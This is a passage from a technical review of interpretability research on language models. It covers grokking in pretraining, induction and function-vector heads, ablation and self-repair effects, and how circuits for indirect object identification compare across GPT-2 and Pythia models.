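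Lv and colleagues trained a 162-million-parameter model on 40 billion tokens and used general training loss to measure fitting. To test copying, they gave the model 50 random sequences, repeated the beginning of one, and checked whether it reproduced the ending. Loss stabilised after about 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy stayed low until 10 billion and surged at 15 billion. Induction heads formed in shallow layers first and deeper ones later. These heads are a known mechanism for copying, but Lv and colleagues did not ablate them to see whether they caused the surge. The delay also compares two different tasks, since a model can predict ordinary text fairly well before it can copy random strings.

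They also found that timing followed the number of weight updates, not tokens. Models that processed 32, 64 or 128 texts at a time per processor all learned to copy after about 38,000 updates, although by then the models with 128 had processed four times as many tokens as those with 32. So when two models show a jump at the same token count, the match may mean little unless their batch sizes were similar.

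Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training text as memorised once the model's loss on it became low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on questions about mathematics, code, common sense and science. They grouped the test questions by the point after which the model always answered them correctly, and matched each group to similar training texts. In the four matched groups they plot, all from mathematics, accuracy rose well after the loss on the training texts had levelled off.

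Both halves of this comparison mean something slightly different from what they mean in small-network grokking. In single-pass training, a text can have low loss before the model has ever seen it, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, and earlier studies might have called that generalisation. The sharp rises in accuracy come partly from grouping questions by the checkpoint at which the model starts getting them right, since each group's accuracy then has to jump around that checkpoint. The grouping doesn't guarantee a delay in the same way, but the delay depends on how well the texts and questions match.

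Li and colleagues also recorded each text's pathway, meaning which experts the model used in each layer. After the loss had levelled off, the pathways of different texts became more alike, and the choice of experts became smoother from layer to layer. Both measures correlated with test accuracy at 0.92 or more in absolute value. However, there were at most ten checkpoints, and with so few, almost any two quantities that drift steadily through training will correlate strongly. The results offer a possible way to monitor training but don't establish a mechanism, because the pathways show which experts are active but not what they compute, and the main experiments did not change the pathways to see whether accuracy followed.

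Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, raise two further objections to the OLMoE study. Its fine-tuning makes it unclear whether pretraining alone caused the effect, and its definition of grokking uses training loss without a validation split. Their own design is closer to the original one. They trained models of 35, 60 and 130 million parameters and tested whether each model gave a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in pairs such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". A pair counted as exposed if its critical phrase ("Paula references" or "Paula reference") appeared word for word in the training text.

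The 60-million-parameter model reached 80% accuracy on exposed pairs 100 to 900 steps before unexposed ones, on five kinds of grammatical contrast. Random groups of the same sizes did not reproduce the lag. Muckatira and colleagues selected the five contrasts from 67 datasets by keeping six where they could measure a delay, then dropping one because it had no lag. Random regrouping also doesn't rule out word frequency as an explanation, since phrases that occur in the training text tend to contain more common words, which models learn earlier. During the transition, a few attention heads began to attend more to the word that determines the correct form. Muckatira and colleagues did not ablate these heads, so they are only candidates for the mechanism behind the delay.

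Barez and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet shown that the quantitative results on grokking transfer to large-scale pretraining. The qualitative claim that a model can fit text first and generalise later is better supported, but it is much weaker than the claim that a large model grokked the way small models do.

### Different mechanisms, same curve

Even a perfect grokking curve would not show which mechanism produced it. Varma and colleagues produced one in a simulation that involved no arithmetic. They used two fixed lookup tables, one correct on all inputs and one correct only on the training inputs, and let training adjust how strongly each contributed to the output. When the fully correct table was more efficient and slower to strengthen, test loss fell late, as in real grokking. When they made it less efficient, test loss never fell, and when both tables strengthened equally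 fast, there was no delay. The curve therefore reflects the relative speed and efficiency of two solutions, whatever those solutions are.

The same training curve can also have different causes. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute grokking on modular addition to competition between weight decay and loss minimization. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simpler model that groks without weight decay.

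The clearest case in a trained transformer comes from He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*. Their task was to combine two facts. Given that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, the model must say when Barack's wife was born. A model that takes the two steps should represent "Michelle", the bridge, in its middle layers. He, Zhang and colleagues checked for the bridge by converting the middle layers' activations directly into predicted words. They varied the training data and got three results:

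| Extra two-step training examples | Delayed jump in accuracy? | Bridge found in middle layers? |
|---|---|---|
| none for the held-out facts | yes | yes |
| held-out facts in both steps | no | yes |
| held-out facts in the second step only | yes | no |

The delay and the mechanism can therefore occur separately. The model may still have a bridge in a form that this method doesn't detect, but further training gave more evidence that the models differ. Those with the bridge could often use a newly learned fact in the first step straight away, while the model without it memorised new facts but failed to combine them. All the models were transformers that reuse the same weights in every layer, and He, Zhang and colleagues caution that the results may not extend to standard transformers.

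### How a metric makes or hides a jump

Sometimes the jump comes from all-or-nothing scoring, which can make steady improvement look sudden. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many reported leaps in ability were artefacts of such metrics. Suppose a model has to reproduce six tokens and gets credit only if all six are right. If it copies each token correctly 50% of the time, independently of the others, it succeeds on about 2% of attempts. At 80% per token it succeeds on about 26%, and at 95% on about 74%.

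The copying test of Lv and colleagues has this structure, with endings of about six tokens. In the same model, the in-context learning score of Olsson and colleagues settled after about 1.85 billion tokens, while copying accuracy rose sharply at 15 billion. Estimates of when this model learned to use its context therefore differ by a factor of about eight, depending on the measure. The copying test is also harder in other ways, so the metric may not explain the whole gap.

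A metric can also hide a change. The in-context learning score is a difference between two losses, and it stays near 0.4 nats whether a model has two layers or forty. Large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage in the first ten tokens, and the subtraction removes it. Olsson and colleagues add that the same 0.4 nats probably represents harder predictions as training goes on. A model could therefore change how it learns from context after the jump without changing its score. Overall loss can hide changes too, because many small abilities that each appear suddenly, at different times, can add up to a smooth curve.

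The way a model is scored doesn't explain every jump. Barez and colleagues cite sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in internal representations. Muckatira and colleagues checked their result by measuring how much more probable the grammatical sentence was than the ungrammatical one, and for most contrasts this margin grew over the same interval as accuracy. But a real jump in behaviour needn't come from a jump in any one part of the model. In controlled experiments that Barez and colleagues describe, many attention heads developed induction-like behaviour gradually, and the sharp change appeared only in their combined effect.

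### Connecting a curve to a mechanism

The smeared-key experiment shows one way to close the gap, and ablating heads at checkpoints throughout training is another. Trott describes a study with Pamela Rivière of how Pythia models distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". The models began to distinguish such senses at around 1,000 steps. In the smallest model, certain heads in layer 3 began attending from "lamb" to "marinated" at the same time. Trott and Rivière then ablated the candidate heads at every checkpoint. This made no difference before the ability appeared, but later it hurt performance more than ablating randomly chosen heads did.

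That pattern is hard to explain if the heads merely formed at the same time as the ability. It doesn't show that the heads account for all of the ability, though. Performance fell but didn't collapse, especially in the larger models, where other heads seemed to do some of the same work. An ablation can establish at most a component's role, so a claim about the algorithm would also require evidence about the intermediate quantities.

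Researchers can also interfere with a mechanism while it is forming. Barez and colleagues reported that, in language models trained to fill in missing words, suppressing attention between grammatically related words delayed the grammatical ability that normally follows this attention pattern. Predicting a mechanism in advance would also help, because nearly all existing studies identify it in the finished model and then trace it back through old checkpoints, which makes it easy to find something that rose at the right time.

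This evidence supports a transfer claim only if it comes from the large model as well as the small one. Collecting it requires checkpoints, which Trott notes most models don't come with. Researchers also have to test the models at the end of training, because the components responsible can change after the jump. Barez and colleagues report cases in which an algorithm persisted but different components came to implement it, and others in which induction heads changed function.

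## Transfer of a functional role: induction heads

The best-known claim that a functional role transfers is about induction heads, a term researchers kept while changing its meaning.

### From a mechanism to a behaviour

In the two-layer models of 2021, "induction head" named a mechanism that Elhage and colleagues had read from the weights. Olsson and colleagues wanted to find induction heads in models with up to 13 billion parameters, where MLP layers make this analysis much harder. They therefore redefined an induction head by what it does when the model reads a repeated sequence of random tokens:

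- Prefix matching: the head attends from the current token to the token that followed its earlier copy.
- Copying: the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

Researchers usually turn prefix matching into a score, the average share of attention that a head sends to the correct token.

In small attention-only models, the behavioural scores correlate well with measures computed from the weights, so the new definition picks out much the same heads as the old one. Olsson and colleagues report this check only for those models. They also saw evidence that heads in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, pass the behavioural test by a different mechanism. In the earlier example, "Mr | D | urs | ley | Mrs | D", the original circuit stores a copy of the first "D" at position 3, and the induction head at position 6 attends there because the copy matches its own token. GPT-2 adds a code for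 each position to the residual stream, so a head in an earlier layer can instead attend from position 6 to the first "D" and copy its position code, 2. The induction head then shifts that code forward by one and attends to position 3.

Both mechanisms have the same role and the behavioural test can't distinguish them, but the first passes a token between the heads and the second passes a position. Overwriting the copy of "D" stored at position 3 should break the first mechanism and leave the second intact.

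The definition also covers heads that do more than copy text literally. In their 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that helps translate between English, French and German by attending to the word that comes next in the other language. It scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. Another head classified lines of invented text by template, putting about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category.

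Many later studies drop the copying test. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, select heads by prefix matching alone and acknowledge that confirming a true induction head would require mechanistic evidence. Prefix matching alone can select heads that attend like induction heads but have the opposite effect. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, examined the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in an ordinary model and in one whose training discouraged copying. Two of the ten in the ordinary model and six of the ten in the other lowered the logit of the correct token.

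Heads with high scores are easy to find. Tom Lieberum, in a comment published with the 2022 paper, reported heads that passed both tests in public models including GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo-2.7B. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top prefix-matching scores between 0.869 and 0.978 in eight small open models, compared with about 0.011 expected for a random head. In Llama-3-8B, Crosbie and Shutova found that about 3% of heads scored at least 0.3, and some reached 0.98.

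### The evidence in 2022

The existence of these heads was only part of what Olsson and colleagues wanted to establish. Their larger hypothesis was that induction heads are the mechanism for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They graded their own evidence as follows:

| Claim about induction heads | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
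| They contribute some in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute the majority | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

The grades fall from left to right mainly because the ablations were done only on small models. In small models with MLPs, removing induction heads clearly reduced in-context learning, but Olsson and colleagues considered this only suggestive evidence that the heads account for the majority of it. For large models, they relied on the phase change in training, on examples such as the translation head, and on an argument from continuity. They argued that small and large models looked alike on all their measurements, and a change of mechanism somewhere in between would be expected to show up in them.

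That argument is weaker than it looks because none of the measurements on large models involved removing a head. A change in how much the heads contribute could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Removing induction heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova ablated heads in two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked the heads by prefix-matching score and replaced the output of each head in the top 1% or 3% with that head's average output on other text. In Llama-3-8B, 1% is about 10 of 1,024 heads. As a control, they ablated the same number of random heads in the same layers.

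They tested few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains a few worked examples of a task and the model has to answer a new case. In one task, the model labelled sequences such as "X H X H" as "Foo" and random letters as "Bar". Guessing gives 50%. With ten examples in the prompt, accuracy was:

| Change to the model | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| Remove top 1% of induction heads | 59.7% | 73.4% |
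| Block only the induction pattern in those heads | 65.3% | 72.1% |
| Remove 1% of heads at random | 85.9% | 86.9% |

The third row comes from a more selective intervention, attention knockout. Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. For instance, the colon before the missing label could no longer attend to the labels after earlier colons. In Llama-3-8B, this reduced accuracy almost as much as removing the heads did, and in InternLM2-20B it reduced accuracy slightly more. The knockout is better evidence about the heads' role than the ablation alone, because it connects the loss of accuracy to one thing the heads do.

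Results on ordinary language tasks were similar, though less uniform. Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. In classifying sentences as subjective or not, removing 1% of Llama-3-8B's heads eliminated 63.8% of that benefit when they were induction heads and 11.8% when they were chosen at random. On hate-speech detection, removing induction heads had no more effect than removing random ones.

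### Function-vector heads

A copying head is limited in few-shot learning because the answer can be missing from the prompt. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", an example from Şahin and colleagues, the model should answer "Cairo". To do this, it has to infer that the task is to name capitals and then apply this to Egypt.

Todd and colleagues and Hendel and colleagues discovered at about the same time that some models carry a compact representation of the task, a function vector. The heads that produce it are function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, identify them with a patching experiment:

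1. Run the model on many prompts for one task and average the head's output.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that Greece might go with Beijing, and the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompts, replacing the head's output with the average from step 1.

The head's score is the resulting gain in the probability of the correct answer:

score = P(correct, with replacement) − P(correct, without replacement)

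The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads. When Yin and Steinhardt added this vector to the residual stream a third of the way through each model, most models recovered most of the accuracy they had lost to shuffling.

Yin and Steinhardt then compared the two kinds of head in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2% of heads on each score. In seven models the two sets didn't overlap, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the scores were correlated, and in most models the function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing the top 20% of heads by induction score therefore also removes many function-vector heads.

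To separate the effects, they removed induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads this way reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads reduced it greatly. The gap widened with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally, so studying only that model would have been misleading about the larger ones.

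The comparison favours function-vector heads to some extent, because their score already measures an effect on few-shot answers, whereas the induction score measures only where a head attends in random text. Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks for scoring and testing, so that a head couldn't do better just because it suited the tasks used for scoring, but they still selected the two kinds of head with scores that measure different things.

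### Two measures of in-context learning

Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons why earlier work favoured induction heads: it used small models, the two kinds of head overlap, and, most important, it used a different measure. Olsson and colleagues had measured the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th, which Yin and Steinhardt call the token-loss difference. On this measure, the result reversed in models above 345 million parameters, where removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads, although the gap shrank as models grew.

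Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the experiment on three models in the 3-billion-parameter class and found the same reversal. One was an ordinary transformer, one had grown during training by duplicating its layers, and one ran a block of layers twice. On both measures, the last two depended more on induction heads than the ordinary one did. How much a role matters can therefore vary between models of similar depth trained on similar data.

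The two measures diverge because ordinary text is repetitive. Şahin and colleagues found that 31.7% of the tokens in their training data completed a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the same context. An induction head can predict many of these tokens, which lowers the loss late in a text but doesn't help the model with tasks such as naming the capital of Egypt.

They used this fact to test the role during training. They trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same text, but one, HAPAX, got no training signal from tokens that completed a repeated pair. HAPAX was 66% less accurate at repeating random sequences, and only one of its 128 heads ever had a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Removing the training signal from the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect on copying.

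HAPAX nevertheless learned tasks whose answers require more than copying. It averaged 19.5% accuracy on 34 such tasks, against 20.6% for the ordinary model. When Şahin and colleagues kept the correct answer out of the examples, HAPAX scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. Meanwhile, HAPAX's token-loss difference got worse during training. These accuracies are low, and the main comparison uses one training run per model, though two additional runs and a 2.8-billion-parameter version showed similar trends.

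Yin and Steinhardt saw many function-vector heads start out with high induction scores, which declined as their function-vector scores rose. They suggested that induction might be a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. Function-vector heads still developed in HAPAX, so a model doesn't seem to need the usual burst of strong induction heads first. But some prefix matching survived, so weaker induction could have helped.

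The difference in measure can't explain the large effects that Crosbie and Shutova found, because they too measured few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt attribute such results to overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads. But if Llama-3-8B resembles their own models, only one or two of the ten heads removed in the 1% condition would have been top function-vector heads. The tasks probably matter too, because the correct answer in the letter tasks was always a label that already appeared in the prompt, so a head could supply it by copying the label from a similar example. Having the correct answer in the examples can help a lot. Without it, the accuracy of Şahin and colleagues' ordinary model on three sentence-level tasks fell from 39.2% to 4.7%.

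Models may also use context in ways other than copying and forming a task vector. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models prompts that define endings for made-up words and ask for a new combination. A model could wrongly copy the ending of the most similar example or correctly combine the definitions. Six models strongly preferred the copied answer and eight the correct one. To suppress copying, Yang and colleagues trained a 360-million-parameter model to stop ten copy-favouring heads from attending to the misleading ending, but the model still never produced the correct form.

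### What an ablation can show

If removing a head harms a behaviour more than removing comparable random heads does, the model was using that head, directly or indirectly. This doesn't show how the head works or that it works alone. In *Reading Without a Reader*, removing the single best induction head significantly reduced copying in three of the small models, but removing the MLP layer at the same depth did comparable or greater damage. A head's contribution can also depend on other heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing a separate group of heads that match contexts made induction heads learn less from context.

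The measure of in-context learning, the difference between loss early and late in the context, can also mislead. It rose when Olsson and colleagues removed heads other than induction heads. Their explanation is that damage to ordinary prediction leaves more tokens for copying to improve, so the difference grows even though the model gets worse.

A weak effect from removing a head is harder to interpret than a strong one, because other heads may do the same job. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, added repeated random sequences to the training text of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. This increased induction activity but didn't consistently improve few-shot learning. Removing the top induction heads caused the largest relative drop in few-shot learning in the models trained only on natural text. Sabry and Belz conclude that the added sequences tended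 to spread induction over more heads and make it more redundant.

Even a head with no duplicate can look unimportant, because later components may compensate for its loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) call this self-repair in *The Hydra Effect*. They found that removing one attention layer caused another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might be expected to teach it to cope with damage. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that models also compensate for the loss of single heads across ordinary training text, although the compensation is imperfect and noisy.

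Some self-repair comes from heads that suppress a token the model is already about to predict. Suppose head A adds 3 to a token's logit and a later suppressing head, B, subtracts 1, for a net effect of 2. Removing A leaves B with nothing to suppress, so B contributes 0 and the logit falls by only 2, even though A was contributing 3. *Copy Suppression* (2023) measured this in the smallest GPT-2 model by removing three heads that copy a name to the output. Two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the compensation that followed.

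Induction heads seemed unimportant for few-shot learning in Yin and Steinhardt's larger models, but self-repair may have hidden some of their contribution. However, the same removals did reduce the token-loss difference, so the rest of the model was not simply replacing whatever the heads had done. The contrast between the two measures is therefore more convincing than the weak few-shot effect alone.

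### Stability of heads across training runs

All of these studies looked for heads with a role the researchers had defined in advance. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) instead asked whether retraining a model from different random weights produces the same heads, whatever their roles. They tested 26 configurations, from 2 layers to the 12-layer, 124-million-parameter GPT-2 small. They trained each 12-layer configuration 5 times and each smaller one 50 times.

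The study compared each head in one model with the heads in the same layer of each retrained model, and scored how closely the attention patterns of the most similar head matched on a fixed set of prompts, with 1 being a perfect match. In an 8-layer model, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable, and the dip was larger in deeper models. Within the later layers, the less stable heads tended to matter more to the model's predictions, although these correlations were small and noisy.

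Training the deeper models with AdamW, an optimizer that applies weight decay separately from the main update, made their heads considerably more stable while barely changing predictive performance. The residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it, so retrained models may reach similar intermediate states while dividing the computation differently among heads.

This is consistent with the finding that induction heads recur, because the stability score compares a head's whole attention pattern, and two heads could both pass the induction test yet differ on other text. But finding an induction head in a second model doesn't mean that the head's other behaviour, or the heads around it, will match those in the first. The largest model in the study has 124 million parameters, so how stable heads are in models with several billion remains an open question.

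### Which claim transferred

The claim that heads with this role exist transferred to large models. Ablations and attention knockout show that models with billions of parameters use heads with high prefix-matching scores, at least for repetitive text and for tasks whose answers appear in the prompt.

The claim that this role explains most in-context learning has not transferred. For few-shot learning, the best comparisons suggest that function-vector heads matter more than induction heads, increasingly so in larger models. Induction heads do matter more for the token-loss difference, but this does not show that they account for most of it. The behavioural test also cannot determine which algorithm the heads in a large model follow, because both the original circuit and GPT-2's position-based mechanism would pass it.

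## When two circuits do the same computation

An induction head does one job, so finding one in a second model leaves most of that model's algorithm unknown. If a behaviour depends on several heads working in sequence, researchers can also compare the order of the jobs and what each head passes to the next. The best-studied example is indirect object identification, in which a model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should predict "Mary", the person who receives the drink.

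### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small does this. The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of 100,000 prompts. It has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, and in their account a circuit of 26 of these heads identifies all the names so far (John, Mary, John), removes any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains.

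Wang and colleagues found the heads by path patching. For each prompt, they made a second one with three unrelated names, in which nobody is the obvious recipient. They then replaced what a head sends along one connection with its value from the second prompt. If "Mary" lost much of its lead over "John" in the logits, the connection mattered. They first looked for heads that affect the output directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on.

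In the order in which the model runs it, the circuit works like this:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and record where it is. Induction heads get the same information by another route. A previous-token head has stored a copy of "John" at the word after it, "and", and the induction heads match the second "John" to that copy.
2. At the final word, "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John", fetch this information and add it to the queries of the name-mover heads.
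3. The name-mover heads attend to earlier names. The signal from step 2 steers them away from "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

The circuit also includes negative name movers, which attend to names and lower their logits, working against the correct answer. Backup name movers take over if the main ones fail, an example of the self-repair described earlier. When Wang and colleagues removed all three main name movers, the lead of "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%.

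The experiments also show that step 1 mainly passes step 2 the location of the first "John" rather than the name itself, a detail that the three-step summary leaves out. Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with values from prompts in which only the name or only the location had changed. Changing the location did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves, while changing the name did less than 8% as much.

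The circuit is a good but incomplete account of the behaviour. When Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside it with average activations, it retained 87% of the model's lead for the correct name. But when they searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, they found gaps as large as 87% of the original lead. The model evidently has other ways to do the task. They did not analyse the MLP layers in detail, although removing all but the first left the model unable to do the task, and they did not check the duplicate-token and induction heads by examining their weights.

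Wang and colleagues also tested the three-step algorithm by adding a sentence about Mary between the opening, which names both people, and the part where John gives something away. Both names then occur twice, so the algorithm would remove both and have nothing to output. On these prompts, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra "John" instead of the extra "Mary", the figure was only 0.4%. Repetition therefore matters as the algorithm predicts, but the model still prefers "Mary" in 77% of the cases where the algorithm gives no answer.

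### The same kinds of head in Pythia

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for this circuit in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints covering 300 billion training tokens. The smallest model never learned the task. In the others, name-mover heads appeared after about 2 to 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in performance. Larger models had larger circuits (a correlation of 0.72), which Tigges and colleagues attribute to more heads sharing each role.

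Individual heads also changed jobs. One head in the 160-million-parameter model began moving names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, while performance stayed level. Tigges and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the algorithm stayed the same during training and was similar across model sizes. They base this on three ratios, each of which compares the effect of the heads they had identified with the effect of all the heads that could act at that point:

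1. How much of the direct effect on the output comes from name-mover heads and copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of a word that is already in the text and that the model is about to predict?
2. How much of the effect on the name movers comes from S-inhibition heads?
3. How much of the effect on the S-inhibition heads comes from induction and duplicate-token heads?

The first ratio was above 70%, and the other two were generally above 50%. In every model with 160 million parameters or more, all three ratios were stable once the circuit had formed.

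This is much better evidence for a shared algorithm than a list of matching heads, because the ratios test the connections between roles as well as the roles themselves. Tigges and colleagues also tested part of what the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers. When they removed the location information but kept the name information, the name movers attended less to the correct name.

The evidence is weaker for the first step of the algorithm. To count in the third ratio, a head only needed an above-average induction or duplicate-token score, and no test showed that these heads pass on the location of the first "John". A ratio just above 50% also means that heads with no known role account for almost half of the effect. "The same algorithm" is therefore a fair description of the Pythia models if it means that they detect the repeated name, steer attention away from it and copy the other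 one. Their circuits differ in the details. For example, the 160-million-parameter model's circuit lacks the duplicate-token heads found in the larger models' circuits.

The comparison with GPT-2 is less favourable, since copy-suppression heads hurt performance in GPT-2 but help in Pythia. In GPT-2, these heads lower the logit of the correct name. In Pythia, both names are already strong candidates when the heads act, and the heads lower the one that occurs more often, which is the incorrect name. If the correct name, "Mary", has a logit of 12 and "John" has a logit of 9, taking 1 from "Mary" reduces its lead from 3 to 2, while taking 1 from "John" increases it to 4.

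The functional role is the same in both families, but it contributes to the task in opposite ways. Pythia also has a second route to the answer, because its copy-suppression heads suppress the repeated name without using the signal from the S-inhibition heads. A description that includes this route fits Pythia but not GPT-2, so the two families share an algorithm only when it is described coarsely enough to leave this route out.

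### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

Tigges and colleagues started from a known circuit and checked whether other models had it. Sun and Toneva developed a test that doesn't require anyone to describe the algorithm. It compares models A and B as follows:

1. Make a variant of A by changing components outside its circuit for the task. These components don't affect the behaviour, so the variant should still run A's algorithm.
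2. Compare A's activations with those of its variant and with those of B, by measuring how well a linear map converts one set into the other. Record 1 if the variant is at least as close to A as B is, and 0 otherwise.
3. Do the same starting from B, and add the two results. Repeat with new variants and take the average, m, which lies between 0 and 2.

The score, called congruity, is

congruity = 1 − |m − 1|

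If A and B have indistinguishable activations, A's variant will be closer to A than B is only about half the time, so m and congruity are both about 1. If each model is always closest to its own variant, m is 2 and congruity is 0. If a model's own variant is closer in 90% of the comparisons, m is 1.8 and congruity is 0.2.

This score separated the sorting solutions from the duplicate-finders in the hand-built networks described earlier. All 600 of those networks were at least 96% accurate, so their answers alone were little help in identifying which solution each one used. Networks built for the same solution scored high with one another even though their architectures varied, so a change of architecture alone doesn't produce a low score.

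For indirect object identification, Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each GPT-2 and Pythia model and ran them on 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between families. These results fit the difference in copy suppression and help clarify the mixed earlier evidence on GPT-2 medium. Wang and colleagues had found that some heads that directly affect GPT-2 medium's output don't attend to the two names, but Merullo and colleagues, whom Sun and Toneva cite, later found the same circuit in the small and medium models.

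Sun and Toneva suggest that interpreting the 160-million-parameter Pythia may be enough to understand the 2.8-billion-parameter one on this task. The scores don't fully support this, because models in one family also share a design and training data, which could make their activations similar even if they run different algorithms. Sun and Toneva's comparison of GPT-2 identifying parts of speech with GPT-2 predicting the next token of ordinary text adds to this concern. Congruity was 0.48, well above the score for two model families doing the same task, though the set-up was somewhat different.

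A better control would include two models from one family that are known to use different algorithms, or two from different families that are known to use the same one. The pattern also had exceptions. For reasons that remain unclear, the 160-million-parameter Pythia showed elevated congruity with GPT-2 medium, as did the 410-million-parameter Pythia with GPT-2 small.

### Different connections, one computation

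Within a single model, researchers can compare two circuits more directly, by counting the connections they have in common. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity:

overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in at least one

Two circuits with 100 connections each, 54 of them shared, have an overlap of 54/146, or 0.37. Low overlap does not necessarily mean that the mechanisms are different.

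Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this inference on a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The model sees five random words and a target, then ten other words, then the first five again, and must produce the target. They varied only how often the words appear in Pythia's training data, using four frequency bands and a control condition. For each of these five conditions, they extracted three circuits from each of five Pythia models, 75 circuits in all. They used an automatic search that deletes a connection if doing so barely changes the model's predictions.

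Circuits from different bands looked different. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, their average overlap was 0.37. However, circuits from the same band, extracted with fresh examples, overlapped by only 0.39. Redundancy in the model can explain this. Suppose that either of two connections is enough to carry some information. The search can delete one without harm, but then it has to keep the other, and a slight difference in the examples may decide which one survives. (In toy networks, exhaustive searches have found many equally valid circuits for one behaviour.)

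Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether connections found for only one band help specifically with that band, by adding them to the connections common to all five conditions. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original one. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy, except in the smallest model, which was poor at the task to begin with.

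This is strong evidence that the differences between bands are mostly by-products of the search. Whole circuits were not perfectly interchangeable, though. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, while circuits found on common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the connections in the circuits for common words. The search also kept or deleted each connection for the whole text, so it could have missed differences in where the model uses a connection within the text.

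They also swapped activations at the final position, both within and between bands, and checked whether the model then produced the target from the other prompt. In the four larger models it did so at least 94% of the time, and almost equally often for both kinds of swap. However, the swap worked best in late layers, where the model may already have computed the answer, so it could succeed even if the two bands had used different algorithms.

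A negative result like this one is convincing only if the method can detect a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying from the text or using a memorised table, depending on the first token of the prompt. In six of these networks, ablations confirmed that the rules depended on different components. Circuits for the same rule transferred almost perfectly between extractions, while connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

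### One task, several circuits

The opposite error is to assume that one task has one circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made variants of four tasks and extracted a circuit for each variant. For indirect object identification, the variants differed in, for example, whether the prompt had two people or three, or whether it used names or single letters. They tested each circuit on the other variants. A circuit failed on a variant if it did worse than that variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

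| Pairs of variants | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Indirect objects, Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Indirect objects, Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| All four tasks and all three models | 43 | 86 | 7 |

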